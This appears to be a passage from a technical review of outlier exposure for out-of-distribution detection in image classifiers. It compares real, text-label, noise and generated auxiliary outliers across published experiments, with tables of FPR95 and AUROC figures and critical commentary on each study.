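Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) compared outlier sets of equal size in *DOS* to separate the effect of variety from that of number. They used a pre-trained network to extract features from 300K Random Images and grouped the images into six clusters with similar features. One training set came from a single cluster, and another drew equally from all six. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the set from six clusters gave a much lower FPR95 across six test datasets. The network trained on one cluster gave more of the test outliers scores close to those of normal images.

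This is good evidence that variety helps when the number of images is fixed, but it compares only the two extremes of variety, and the result for one cluster may depend on which cluster was used. Clusters in this pool average about 50,000 images, so even the narrow set must have contained many kinds of object. The network also had an extra output class for outliers instead of OE's uniform target.

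Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, varied the number of outlier images and the number of classes separately. Their normal data was again CIFAR-100, and their outlier pool was a low-resolution copy of ImageNet with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. Detection stayed fairly stable when they cut the number of images but kept all the classes. It became significantly worse with every method they compared when they cut the number of classes and kept the number of images at about 128,000, a tenth of the pool.

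ImageNet has about 1,300 images per class, so 128,000 different images must come from at least 100 classes. More variety therefore still helped well beyond the 30 to 50 classes at which Hendrycks and colleagues' results levelled off. One possible reason for the difference is that Yao and colleagues used a hundred normal classes instead of ten. Another is that CIFAR-100 covers a limited range of subjects, so adding more of its classes brings little new. Some ImageNet classes also overlap with CIFAR classes, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, so removing classes may have changed the overlap as well as the variety.

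Adding more outliers also helped only a little with full-size photographs. Jiang and colleagues used ten ImageNet classes as normal data and the other 990 as outliers. Plain OE had an FPR95 of 26.1% with a quarter of the outlier pool and 23.8% with all of it. Even a quarter of the pool is over 300,000 images, so this doesn't contradict the gains that other researchers found with much smaller outlier sets.

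A varied pool can still lead to narrow training if the method for choosing outliers favours one region of it. When Jiang and colleagues sorted outliers into six clusters, picking those that were hardest for the network took nearly twice as many images from one cluster as from another. On CIFAR-100 with 300K Random Images, this strategy gave an FPR95 of 50.2%, compared with 39.9% for random choice. Their method, DOS, groups each batch of candidates into many clusters and takes the hardest image from each, which lowered the FPR95 to 24.4%. All three strategies used the same loss. Detection got worse when DOS used fewer clusters, but since it takes one image per cluster, fewer clusters may also have meant fewer outliers.

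Some ways of altering pictures add more variety than others. When Yao and colleagues added noise to their outliers, masked out patches or changed the colours, the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was between 19% and 24%. Blending random pairs of outliers gave a lower FPR95 of 12.6%. They assume the blends count as new kinds of object. Even if they don't, the blends differ more from the original pictures than recoloured copies do.

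These results suggest that, for a fixed number of images, using a few images of each of many subjects works better than using many images of a few subjects. They apply to classifiers with many normal classes and to outlier sets of tens of thousands of images or more. None of these studies ran the same test with a much smaller set, such as 200 outliers.

### When 15 million photographs did worse than 300,000

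In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) trained CIFAR-10 networks without outliers, with 300K Random Images, and with YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million photographs from Flickr. If only number and breadth mattered, YFCC-15M would probably work best.

They used two groups of tests. In the first, the test outliers came from six other datasets. In the second, the networks were trained on some classes of a dataset, and the test outliers came from its remaining classes or from classes of a similar dataset. The table gives AUROC with the MSP as the score.

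| Test outliers | No auxiliary outliers | 300K Random Images | YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six other datasets, average | 93.4% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| Textures | 91.4% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 90.8% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| LSUN, resized (scenes) | 94.9% | 98.5% | 94.4% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 94.3% | 98.6% | 94.5% |
| Unseen classes, average of four tests | 88.9% | 93.2% | 87.5% |
| Four CIFAR-10 classes, after training on the other six | 91.8% | 96.3% | 90.2% |

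YFCC has fifty times as many images as the smaller set but did worse on both averages. On unseen classes, it did slightly worse than no outliers. Results within the first average were mixed. YFCC was better than the smaller set on textures and Places365, and its deficit comes almost entirely from resized LSUN and iSUN, where it made practically no difference. On the other four datasets, it averaged 99.1%, against 98.6% for the smaller set.

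Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the auxiliary outliers are to the test outliers. For each test outlier, they found the closest auxiliary images in a network's feature space and averaged the distances. The AUROC was lower where this average distance was larger. The evidence is a correlation across a limited number of datasets, and they found no clear link between detection and distance to YFCC when they fine-tuned CLIP, a network pre-trained on images and captions. They suspect this is because CLIP had already been trained on the YFCC photographs.

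Other differences between the two pools could have contributed. The 300,000 images come from 80 Million Tiny Images, which is also the source of CIFAR's images. YFCC's Flickr photographs, shrunk to the same size, may be easier to tell from CIFAR by their processing alone. This would explain why YFCC failed on the unseen CIFAR classes in particular.

A filter removed the CIFAR classes from the 300K set, but Wang and colleagues mention no such filter for YFCC. YFCC must contain cats, dogs and cars, and using them as outliers could have lowered the networks' confidence on normal images.

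Training was too short to make much use of the extra photographs anyway. It ran for 200 passes over CIFAR-10, or 10 million normal images counting repeats. If each batch had equal numbers of normal images and outliers, a network would have trained on each of the 300,000 images about 33 times, but would not have got through YFCC once.

### Where outlier exposure loses its lead

Even the 300K set helped much less when there were more normal classes. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, Wang and colleagues report that OE raised the average AUROC only from 78.7% to 79.6%. It helped with house numbers (83.6% to 93.9%) and textures (78.4% to 87.8%), but lowered AUROC on both versions of LSUN and on iSUN by four to seven points.

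They also trained larger networks on full-size photographs and tested them on unseen classes of the same general type. An ImageNet classifier met other ImageNet classes, a bird classifier met other species, and classifiers of cars and aircraft met other models. The auxiliary outliers were either scene photographs from Places or the YFCC photographs. These AUROC values average an easy and a hard test for each dataset, with the largest logit as the score:

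| Normal data | No auxiliary outliers | Places | YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.7% | 79.0% | 76.0% |
| Birds | 83.8% | 76.5% | 72.7% |
| Cars | 88.1% | 84.9% | 77.7% |
| Aircraft | 86.6% | 83.8% | 70.4% |
| Average | 84.1% | 81.0% | 74.2% |

The last row is the plain mean of the scores. Wang and colleagues report lower averages for OE, 80.8% and 71.1%, which don't match their individual results. By either average, OE was now worse than ordinary training, though it had been the best method on CIFAR-10.

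Most of the damage is on birds, cars and aircraft. A network needs features such as plumage and beak shape to detect an unfamiliar bird, but it can learn to reject landscapes without them. Fifteen million varied photographs therefore help little if almost none of them differ from the normal data in the relevant way. Wang and colleagues found a sign of this when they searched the training data for the images most similar to each test outlier. The closest matches were auxiliary outliers in the CIFAR-10 experiments, but not consistently on the large datasets.

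Yao and colleagues got a compatible result using 200 ImageNet classes as normal data and the other 800 as outliers. On test outliers similar to the normal classes, OE lowered the FPR95 from 70.4% to 59.1%. On dissimilar ones, including textures and close-up photographs of plants and animals, it made little difference (54.5% without OE and 55.0% with it), so even 800 object classes from one collection did not cover outliers in general.

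In Jiang and colleagues' experiment with ten ImageNet classes, OE cut the FPR95 from 67.0% to 23.8% on full-size photographs, so image size alone does not explain the failures on the large benchmarks. OE seems to work less well when the normal data has many classes or when the outliers differ from it only in fine details, and the large benchmarks have both problems.

### What the diversification theorem proves

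Yao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for variety. They consider a detector h that labels each image as normal or as an outlier. It trains on a mixture of normal images and auxiliary outliers, and in use it meets a mixture of normal images and all possible outliers. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error in use is at most

$$\hat{\epsilon}_{\text{train}}(h)+\epsilon(h,h^*_{\text{aux}})+\sup_{g\in H^*_{\text{aux}}}\epsilon_{\text{test}}(g,h^*_{\text{ood}})+R(H)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2M}}+\beta .$$

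The first term is the error on the training images. The second measures how far h is from a detector that is ideal for the training mixture. Yao and colleagues assume that good training makes both terms small. R(H) measures how flexible the available detectors are, M is the number of training images, and β is a constant that depends on how well any detector could do.

The variety of auxiliary outliers affects the third term. H*_aux is the set of all detectors that are ideal for the training mixture, and h*_ood is a detector that is ideal for the mixture met in use. The term is the largest disagreement between h*_ood and any member of H*_aux. Suppose the normal images are animals and the auxiliary outliers are all furniture. A detector that accepts animals and bridges but rejects furniture makes no mistakes in training, so it belongs to H*_aux, although it fails on every bridge. Adding pictures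 of bridges to the auxiliary set removes this detector from H*_aux.

The theorem generalises the example. Yao and colleagues call one auxiliary distribution more diverse than another if it covers everything the other covers and some additional classes. Any detector that is ideal for the more diverse distribution is also ideal for the less diverse one, so adding classes can't enlarge the set of ideal detectors. The worst detector in the new set can't be worse than the worst in the original set, so the third term can't increase. With the other terms unchanged, the upper bound on the error can't increase either.

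The proof makes several assumptions. One is that all auxiliary images are true outliers, which was not strictly the case for Yao and colleagues' own ImageNet pool. Another is that a single available detector is ideal for both the auxiliary outliers and all other outliers. To justify this, Yao and colleagues cite a result that narrow but sufficiently deep networks can approximate any suitable function as closely as desired. This leaves a small gap in the argument, because a close approximation to an ideal detector is still not ideal. A more serious problem is that networks of unlimited depth can fit any labelling of the training images, which makes R(H) so large that the bound on the error can exceed 100% and become uninformative.

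Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem compares upper bounds on error, not actual errors. A detector can get worse even when its upper bound falls, and the inequality also allows the bounds to be equal. Real detectors can get worse on particular outliers, as Hofmann and colleagues' translation model did on legal and medical texts after training with auxiliary sentences.

The definition of diversity also excludes most of the choices people face. It ranks two pools only if one contains the whole range of the other, so it can't rank 300K Random Images against YFCC-15M. It also doesn't apply when the total number of images is fixed, because adding a class then means removing images from the old ones. The theorem supports adding clean pictures of new subjects to a pool without removing any existing images, but it doesn't predict how much they will help.

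## Few outliers, or only their names, with pre-trained networks

Most of the image networks described so far started from random weights. They had to learn to tell a deer from a horse using only the normal images and the outliers, so a small outlier set left them without many useful features. A network pre-trained on millions of varied images already has most of those features. It turns each image into a vector, called an embedding, and images of different kinds of object tend to have embeddings that lie apart. Training with a few outliers then only has to teach the network which regions of that space to reject.

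### Ten images from the classes to be detected

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the test outliers. They took a vision transformer (a type of image network) pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, and fine-tuned it to classify CIFAR-100. Without any outliers in training, it reached an AUROC of 96.2% with the Mahalanobis distance as the score, compared with about 85% for the best earlier method. This distance measures how far an embedding lies from the nearest class centre, relative to the usual spread within classes. With the MSP as the score, the same network reached 92.1%.

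They then added a few outliers, a setting they call few-shot outlier exposure:

1. They freeze the network and compute embeddings for the normal training images and the few outliers.
2. On these embeddings they train a small linear classifier, with one output for each of the K normal classes and one for each of the O outlier classes.
3. During training they repeat the outliers so that an outlier class appears about as often as a normal one. With 50,000 normal images in 100 classes and one image from each of ten outlier classes, each outlier appears (50,000/10) × (10/100) = 500 times as often as a normal image.
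4. The score for a new image is the sum of its probabilities for the K normal classes. A low sum marks an outlier.

| Outliers per CIFAR-10 class | Total outliers | AUROC, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 first | AUROC, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 96.2% | Not reported |
| 1 | 10 | 98.7% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 20 | 99.0% | 92.9% |
| 10 | 100 | 99.5% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 97.7% |

Training with ten outlier images cut the remaining error by about two-thirds, and adding 990 more cut it by only one more percentage point. Some of the first gain may come from the change in scoring method, because the top row uses the Mahalanobis distance and the others use the new classifier.

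Fine-tuning on the normal data helped more than adding outliers. Even with 100 outliers, the network without fine-tuning stayed below the 96.2% that the fine-tuned network reached with none. Knowing each outlier's class also mattered less after fine-tuning, when putting all the outliers into a single class worked almost as well as keeping their classes separate.

The task is much easier than ordinary OE, because the ten outliers come from the same ten classes as the test outliers. For example, the classifier trains on one frog image and then has to reject other frogs. When Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-100 classifier to general web images instead, its detection of CIFAR-10 hardly improved. The 98.7% therefore applies to someone who knows which outliers to expect, and it doesn't measure how well the same ten images would work against an eleventh class. Fort and colleagues have such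 users in mind, such as a team that retrains its model regularly and adds each outlier it has caught to the training data.

The gain was larger on a harder task, identifying bacteria from short DNA sequences. The normal data came from ten classes discovered before 2011, and the test outliers came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. A transformer pre-trained on unlabelled sequences reached about 77% without outliers and 86% with ten sequences from each outlier class. Even with these 600 outliers, the result was well below the one on photographs, so a handful of outliers isn't always enough for a pre-trained network.

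### CLIP with and without outlier images

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million captioned images to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. Liznerski and colleagues used it for one-vs-rest tests without any further training images. When ships were the normal class, for example, they compared each test image with the texts "a photo of a ship" and "a photo of something", and used the softmax probability of the second text as the outlier score. They also fine-tuned CLIP on this score with normal images and the full outlier sets.

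| Normal data | CLIP, no training images | CLIP fine-tuned with OE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet-30 | 99.88% | 99.90% |
| CUB (bird species) | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| DTD (textures) | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.0% | 94.7% |
| MNIST (digits) | 59.0% | 96.0% |

CLIP already did so well on everyday photographs that OE could improve it only a little. Without any further training images, it beat networks trained from scratch with full outlier sets by 13 points on birds and 17 on textures. On handwritten digits, CLIP was barely better than chance. OE fixed this, but the outlier set was mostly handwritten letters, and a network trained from scratch on the same data did even better, at 98.4%.

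The table overstates the outliers' contribution because fine-tuning also introduced normal images. PANDA, which adapts a network pre-trained on ImageNet to the normal class, provides a fairer comparison. On CIFAR-10, it scored 96.2% with normal images alone and 98.9% with outliers added.

### Whether pre-training has already covered the outliers

A network may detect an "unfamiliar" class well because its pre-training data included that class. ImageNet-21k and CIFAR-10 both have labels for ordinary animals and vehicles. Fort and colleagues tested how much the labels matter by using a transformer pre-trained without them, which reached an AUROC of 88.8% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. A transformer pre-trained with labels reached 93.1% when they stopped its fine-tuning early to match the first transformer's classification accuracy. The labels helped, but the transformer pre-trained without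 them still beat the earlier record of about 85%.

Liznerski and colleagues raise the same objection to their own CLIP results. They reply that CLIP's developers removed the data that overlapped with the test tasks and found an insignificant drop in average performance. This answers the worry about memorised pictures better than the worry about familiar classes, since CLIP's 400 million captioned training images from the web must include many other pictures of dogs and ships. Liznerski and colleagues still call the reliance on pre-trained models somewhat problematic, and they excluded networks pre-trained on ImageNet from their ImageNet comparison because they considered including them unfair.

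How much this matters depends on the use. If a deployed system will mostly receive images of things that people often photograph, pre-training on similar images is a real advantage. For a new type of manufacturing fault or an unusual scientific image, CLIP's 59.0% on digits is a better guide to performance than its 98.5% on CIFAR-10.

### Outliers given as words

Because CLIP compares images with text, a user can supply outliers by name, without any images. Fort and colleagues gave CLIP the names of the CIFAR-100 classes as normal labels, and adding the names of the CIFAR-10 classes as outlier labels raised the AUROC from 69.5% to 94.7%. With house numbers as the test outliers, adding the single outlier label "number" raised it from 93.1% to 99.7%. Both tests again used the correct names of the test outliers, which a user would seldom have.

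Later methods choose the labels without knowing the test classes. A common score, which NegLabel introduced in 2024, is

$$S(x)=\frac{\sum_{y\in\text{normal}}e^{\cos(x,y)/\tau}}{\sum_{y\in\text{normal}}e^{\cos(x,y)/\tau}+\sum_{y\in\text{outlier}}e^{\cos(x,y)/\tau}},$$

where cos(x, y) is the similarity between the embeddings of image x and label y, and τ is usually 0.01. Small differences in similarity count for a lot. Suppose a picture of a zebra has a similarity of 0.28 to the normal label "horse" and 0.31 to the outlier label "zebra". The outlier term is then e³, or about 20, times as large, and S is about 0.05.

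Too many outlier labels can cause false alarms even if none of them fits. If a picture of a horse has a similarity of 0.28 to "horse" and only 0.19 to each of 2,000 outlier labels, S is 0.80. With 10,000 such labels, S falls to 0.45.

### Labels proposed by a language model

In *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ask GPT-3.5 for the outlier labels. Their method, EOE, has three prompts. For far outliers, the language model groups the normal classes into broad categories and lists unrelated things that look like them. For near outliers, it names a few look-alikes of each class. For fine-grained tasks, such as telling known bird species from unknown ones, it lists other members of the same group. The score is the highest probability of a normal label minus β times the highest probability of an outlier label,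 with β = 0.25.

In the table and the text below, FPR95 is calculated with normal images as the positive class. "True names" means the researchers supplied the names of the test outliers, to see how well perfect labels would do.

| Test | Normal names only | With proposed labels | With true names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far: ImageNet-1K against scenes (Places) | 44.7% | 30.2% | 13.2% |
| Far: ImageNet-1K against textures | 57.9% | 57.5% | 24.3% |
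| Near: 10 and 20 similar ImageNet classes, each against the other | 11.2% | 9.1% | 0.2% |
| Fine-grained: unseen birds, cars, foods and pets | 68.7% | 60.5% | 40.0% |

The proposed labels gave nearly half the benefit of the true names on scenes, about a fifth on near outliers and almost none on textures. Even an incorrect label can help, as when CLIP matched steam locomotives to the proposed label "submarine", which was enough to reject them. For birds, even the true names left an FPR95 of 61.2%, so the main limit there is CLIP's ability to connect species names with pictures.

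The number of labels had a modest effect after the first hundred. Against the four far outlier sets for ImageNet-1K, the average FPR95 was 42.8% with no outlier labels, 33.4% with 100, 32.9% with 300 and 30.1% with 500. On the near test the average hides two opposite trends:

| Look-alikes per normal class | 10 classes normal | 20 classes normal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 17.4% | 11.2% |
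| 1 | 7.4% | 9.4% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 13.9% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 3.6% | 16.2% | 9.9% |

No single number suits both directions, and the weight β can matter more than the number. With three look-alikes per class, raising β from 0.25 to 1 increased the average from 9.1% to 31.3%. On the fine-grained test with 500 labels, raising β to 0.75 lowered the FPR95 from 60.5% to 54.5%.

EOE also depends on a language model whose training covered the normal classes, and on a user who knows which type of outlier to expect. Cao and colleagues found that the far prompt alone still outperformed the normal names in most of their tests.

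### How distant the words should be

NegLabel does the opposite of EOE and selects words unlike the normal classes. According to *NegRefine* (2025), it ranks the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large database of English words, by similarity to the normal labels and keeps the least similar 15%.

Cao and colleagues found look-alikes better than unrelated or dissimilar labels, but they show this for ten normal classes and test outliers chosen to resemble them. With the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K, look-alikes did worse. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ANTS*, report these FPR95 values:

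| Outlier labels | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|
| NegLabel's distant words | 68.2% | 27.3% |
| Look-alikes of all the normal classes | 74.4% | 53.8% |
| Look-alikes of the 8% of classes that CLIP predicts most often for recent test images | 63.1% | 23.4% |

Most outliers resemble only a few of the thousand classes. Look-alikes of the other classes catch few outliers but can still draw probability away from normal images. Look-alikes of those few classes work best, but this method identifies the classes from test images, so it needs a system that is already in use.

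The evidence for EOE is also less consistent on large near benchmarks. On the same two near sets for ImageNet-1K, Cao and colleagues report an FPR95 of 79.8% for EOE and 84.1% for a baseline that uses only the normal names. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues report 82.9% for EOE and 79.0% for the baseline, so the baseline does better in their results.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, also choose distant words but measure distance differently. NegLabel compares words with other words, although CLIP was trained to compare words with images, so a word can be far from every normal label and still match a normal picture. In one of their examples, "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, fits a picture of a triceratops better than "triceratops" does.

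InterNeg averages the embeddings of 16 normal images per class. It keeps a word only if, for every class, the word is farther from the class's average than the class's own name is. It then sums these extra distances over all classes and takes the 2,000 words with the largest totals. *TINS* (2026) has since adopted this selection rule.

By itself, the new distance lowered the average FPR95 against the four far outlier sets for ImageNet-1K only from 25.4% to 24.1%. Adding InterNeg's second step, which turns confidently rejected test images into additional outlier embeddings, lowered it to 14.0%.

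The source of the words mattered much more than the distance measure. When Xu and colleagues replaced WordNet with the Common-20K word list, NegLabel's FPR95 rose from 25.4% to 43.0%. With a third list, it was 32.1%. A user with a narrow vocabulary would therefore gain more from a better word list than from a better distance measure.

There is no standard number of words either. NegLabel's usual setting is 10,000, and *ClusterMine* (2025) runs it with 40,000. InterNeg worked best on ImageNet-1K with roughly 2,000 to 9,000, but Xu and colleagues used 70,000 on CIFAR to match an earlier method.

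The words' distance from the normal classes is a poor guide to whether they lie close to the test outliers. *NegAS* (2026), which applies outlier labels to object detection, measures the similarity between its labels and the test outliers. The average was 0.65 on the MS-COCO dataset and only 0.40 on OpenImages. Adding random noise to the label embeddings, which spreads them over a wider area, helped on OpenImages but hardly at all on MS-COCO, where the labels already covered the outliers well.

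Words and pictures also seem to have different strengths. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, Xu and colleagues list these AUROC values:

| Method | Outliers supplied as | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure with MSP | Images | 88.3% | 81.4% |
| NegLabel | Words | 70.6% | 89.7% |
| InterNeg | Words and rejected test images | 85.5% | 96.4% |

The OE figures come from earlier benchmark results, so the networks differ as well as the outliers. Even so, NegLabel trails OE by almost 18 points on near outliers, which is a reason not to replace a good set of outlier pictures with a word list when the expected outliers resemble the normal classes.

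## Photographs, noise, textures, fractals and generated images as outliers

Outlier labels only work with models such as CLIP. Other image networks need outlier images, and most of the experiments so far used photographs. Noise would be more convenient, since it doesn't have to be collected and can't accidentally contain an object the network should accept. Generators can also now produce images on request. How well these substitutes work depends on what a network has to learn to reject them.

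### Why noise teaches so little

Early in their work, Hendrycks and colleagues used training images with added noise as auxiliary outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting new kinds of outlier.

Added noise is easy for a network to detect. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, say a and b. Adding independent noise with variance σ² to each raises their expected squared difference from (a − b)² to (a − b)² + 2σ². A CIFAR image has about 3,000 pixel values, so the average squared difference across the image is a reliable sign of noise unless the noise is faint. A network can compute this average with a few small filters and use it to give every noisy image a nearly uniform output. Learning what the objects look like then no longer reduces the loss. A clean photograph of a bridge lacks the noise,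 so the network treats it as before.

Training on photographs, by contrast, helps models detect noise. After Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to web images, its FPR95 (with outliers as the positive class) fell from 14.4% to 0.7% on Gaussian noise. It fell from 47.6% to 0.5% on images whose pixels randomly take one of two extreme values. Their density estimator improved much less, and its FPR95 on the two-valued noise was still 50.3%.

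Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Dataset Distillation*, compared noise and photographs directly as outliers. They used dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images that can train a network almost as well. They distilled the outliers along with the normal data and trained networks on ten distilled images per class. The AUPR here treats normal images as the positive class.

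| Auxiliary outliers | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 67.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Uniform noise | 66.7% | 70.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 66.3% | 69.9% |
| 300K Random Images | 70.1% | 73.5% |

Noise gave about half the AUROC gain of the web images. Photographs of house numbers did no better than noise, so using real photographs isn't enough if they all show the same sort of thing.

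All five detectors are weak, so the table's results are of limited use to someone with a full training set. A network trained on so few images may benefit from even crude outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found no such benefit with ordinary training sets, but they made their outliers by distorting training images, while the noise in the table appears to be pure noise.

Stronger networks also do worse when noise replaces photographs. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) tested two existing methods that use Tiny ImageNet as auxiliary outliers, replacing those images with house numbers, handwritten digits or Gaussian noise. Both methods became notably worse at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

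### Images from generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. In 2018, Lee and colleagues used a GAN to make outliers near the training classes. Hendrycks and colleagues reran that team's code, then fine-tuned the resulting network with real web images. As before, outliers are the positive class for FPR95.

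| Training | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary outliers | 32.3% | 88.1% | 66.6% | 67.2% |
| GAN outliers | 37.3% | 89.6% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| GAN outliers, then OE with real images | 11.8% | 97.2% | 49.0% | 77.9% |

The GAN images slightly improved the overall ranking but caused more false alarms on CIFAR-10 at the strict threshold. Real images then brought a much larger improvement. The last row doesn't isolate their effect because that network had also trained with the GAN, but OE without a GAN had a similar FPR95 of 9.5% in the main CIFAR-10 experiment.

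Lee and colleagues tuned a separate GAN and classifier for each set of test outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues used one network with default settings for all the sets, which is a harder test for the GAN but closer to real use.

Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, got worse results with the same GAN method. On CIFAR-100, the method raised the FPR95 (with normal images as the positive class) from 80.2% to 87.4% and lowered classification accuracy from 79.0% to 70.1%.

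### Images from diffusion models

Diffusion models produce much more realistic pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps, often guided by a text prompt. A user could simply prompt one for objects outside the training classes, but it is hard to describe in words an image that lies just beyond a class. Du and colleagues' method, Dream-OOD, therefore alters the numerical representation of the prompt:

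1. It trains an image encoder on the normal data so that the embedding of each image aligns with the diffusion model's embedding of the class name.
2. It finds training images at the edge of the data, whose nearest neighbours in this space are relatively far away.
3. It draws random points around each of these images and keeps the one farthest from the training data.
4. It puts that point into the prompt in place of the class name, and the diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, turns the prompt into a picture.

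Du and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each of 100 ImageNet classes, or 100,000 in total. Generating the images took about ten hours, training the encoder took eight, and training the detector took another eight and a half. Training an ordinary classifier took about eight hours.

They also trained a CIFAR-100 detector with 300K Random Images in the same configuration. At the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, the detector trained with Dream-OOD's generated images accepted 40.3% of outliers (its FPR95), against 54.3% for the one trained with real images. The real images gave the higher AUROC, at 91.3% against 90.2%, so they must do better at some other thresholds. A system that can reject only 5% of its normal inputs would do better with the generated images.

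The 14-point gap in FPR95 makes the comparison look more decisive than it is. Other groups got better results from real images on CIFAR-100, such as the 27.7% that Zhu and colleagues report for plain OE, although their networks and test sets differed. Du and colleagues may also have chosen the training settings to suit the generated images.

Dream-OOD's results also vary widely between test sets. Its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 1.1% for iSUN, 24.3% for LSUN and 70.9% for Places365, although all three contain scenes. Content alone is unlikely to explain these differences, so the detector may partly be responding to how the test images were resized or compressed.

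Simpler ways of using the diffusion model did somewhat worse. On CIFAR-100, prompting with the names of other classes gave an FPR95 of 49.9%, and adding random noise to the class-name embeddings gave 45.3%. Averaging the embeddings of two classes gave 43.4%, but Du and colleagues noticed that this tended to produce ordinary pictures of the training classes instead of images between the two.

Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, instead start from the training images whose embeddings need the fewest small steps to change the classifier's prediction. They push these embeddings a little past the boundary between classes and use the diffusion model to turn the results into pictures. This lowered the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from Dream-OOD's 40.3% to 10.7% and raised the AUROC from 90.2% to 97.4%.

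The improvement was much smaller on a hundred ImageNet classes, from 38.8% to 35.4%. BOOD did particularly badly on textures there, with an FPR95 of 51.9%, compared with 12.9% for a nearest-neighbour detector that trains on no outliers. Liao and colleagues' main results compare BOOD with other synthesis methods and with detectors that use no auxiliary outliers, so they don't show whether its generated images work better than photographs as outliers. On CIFAR-100, Yao and colleagues had already reached 12.6% by blending pairs of real outliers, though on a different set of tests.

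Dream-OOD's successor, NCIS, replaces the random step away from the training data with a learned, non-linear one. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) uses both methods as baselines. *GOOD* (2025) uses a classifier to steer the diffusion model towards unusual images during denoising. One limitation given in the paper is that the pre-trained generator may restrict how varied the outliers are. This is a concern for users whose inputs look nothing like the generator's training images.

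Some methods generate outliers as vectors in the network's feature space instead of as images. VOS, an early example, samples vectors that are unlikely under a Gaussian model of each class. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) reports an FPR95 for VOS of 30.6% on CIFAR-10 and 72.0% on CIFAR-100, against 4.0% and 47.0% for OE with real outliers. VOS had slightly higher classification accuracy than OE, by about two points on CIFAR-100.

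### Outliers made from the training images

Another option is to damage or edit the normal images until they no longer show their class. The outlier then has the same source, resolution and compression as the original, so a network can't use differences between cameras or websites to reject it. But the edit can leave its own traces, as the early experiment with noise showed.

Ma and colleagues make outliers from training images by shuffling patches, inverting colour channels, blurring the picture into a mosaic, or applying speckle noise. They report that, in their distilled setting, these outliers work about as well as real ones or better. They warn that the changes must remove the object's identity. If a cat with inverted colours is still clearly a cat, the loss trains the network to give low-confidence predictions for cats.

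*Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024) makes outliers by corrupting the object in an image and leaving the background alone. The method computes how strongly each pixel affects the score of the correct class, then either adds a large multiple of this gradient to the image or shuffles the most influential pixels. In a photograph of a waterbird, this ruins the bird but keeps the lake. A network that has learned to recognise waterbirds by the water would give the ruined image high confidence, so the loss pushes it to rely on the bird. Early in training, the network hasn't yet learned which pixels matter, so the method may produce "outliers" that are still normal images.

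Mirzaei and colleagues' method, RODEO, edits training images with a diffusion model. It finds words close to the class name, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw". It partly covers a training image with noise, then removes the noise while steering the image towards one of these descriptions. It discards any result that CLIP still matches too closely to the original class.

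RODEO was compared with six other kinds of outlier, with the same detector each time. Most of the tests are one-vs-rest, and the scores are AUROC.

| Auxiliary outliers | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | MVTec-AD | Head CT | Covid-19 scans | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 64.4% | 60.1% | 62.7% | 41.9% | 59.0% | 40.7% | 54.8% |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3% | 90.0% | 93.0% | 64.6% | 61.8% | 62.7% | 76.6% |
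| Normal images blended with ImageNet | 59.4% | 59.6% | 74.2% | 58.5% | 54.4% | 69.2% | 62.6% |
| Diffusion model trained on normal images and stopped early | 29.5% | 76.0% | 52.2% | 43.5% | 63.7% | 42.7% | 51.3% |
| Pre-trained GAN | 67.4% | 80.3% | 63.7% | 62.8% | 71.5% | 39.6% | 64.2% |
| Dream-OOD | 58.2% | 80.5% | 66.8% | 55.0% | 69.9% | 44.1% | 62.4% |
| RODEO | 87.4% | 99.4% | 95.6% | 61.5% | 87.3% | 79.6% | 85.1% |

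The last column is the plain mean of the six scores. Mirzaei and colleagues report 56.3% for the early-stopped diffusion model, but that figure doesn't match the model's individual results.

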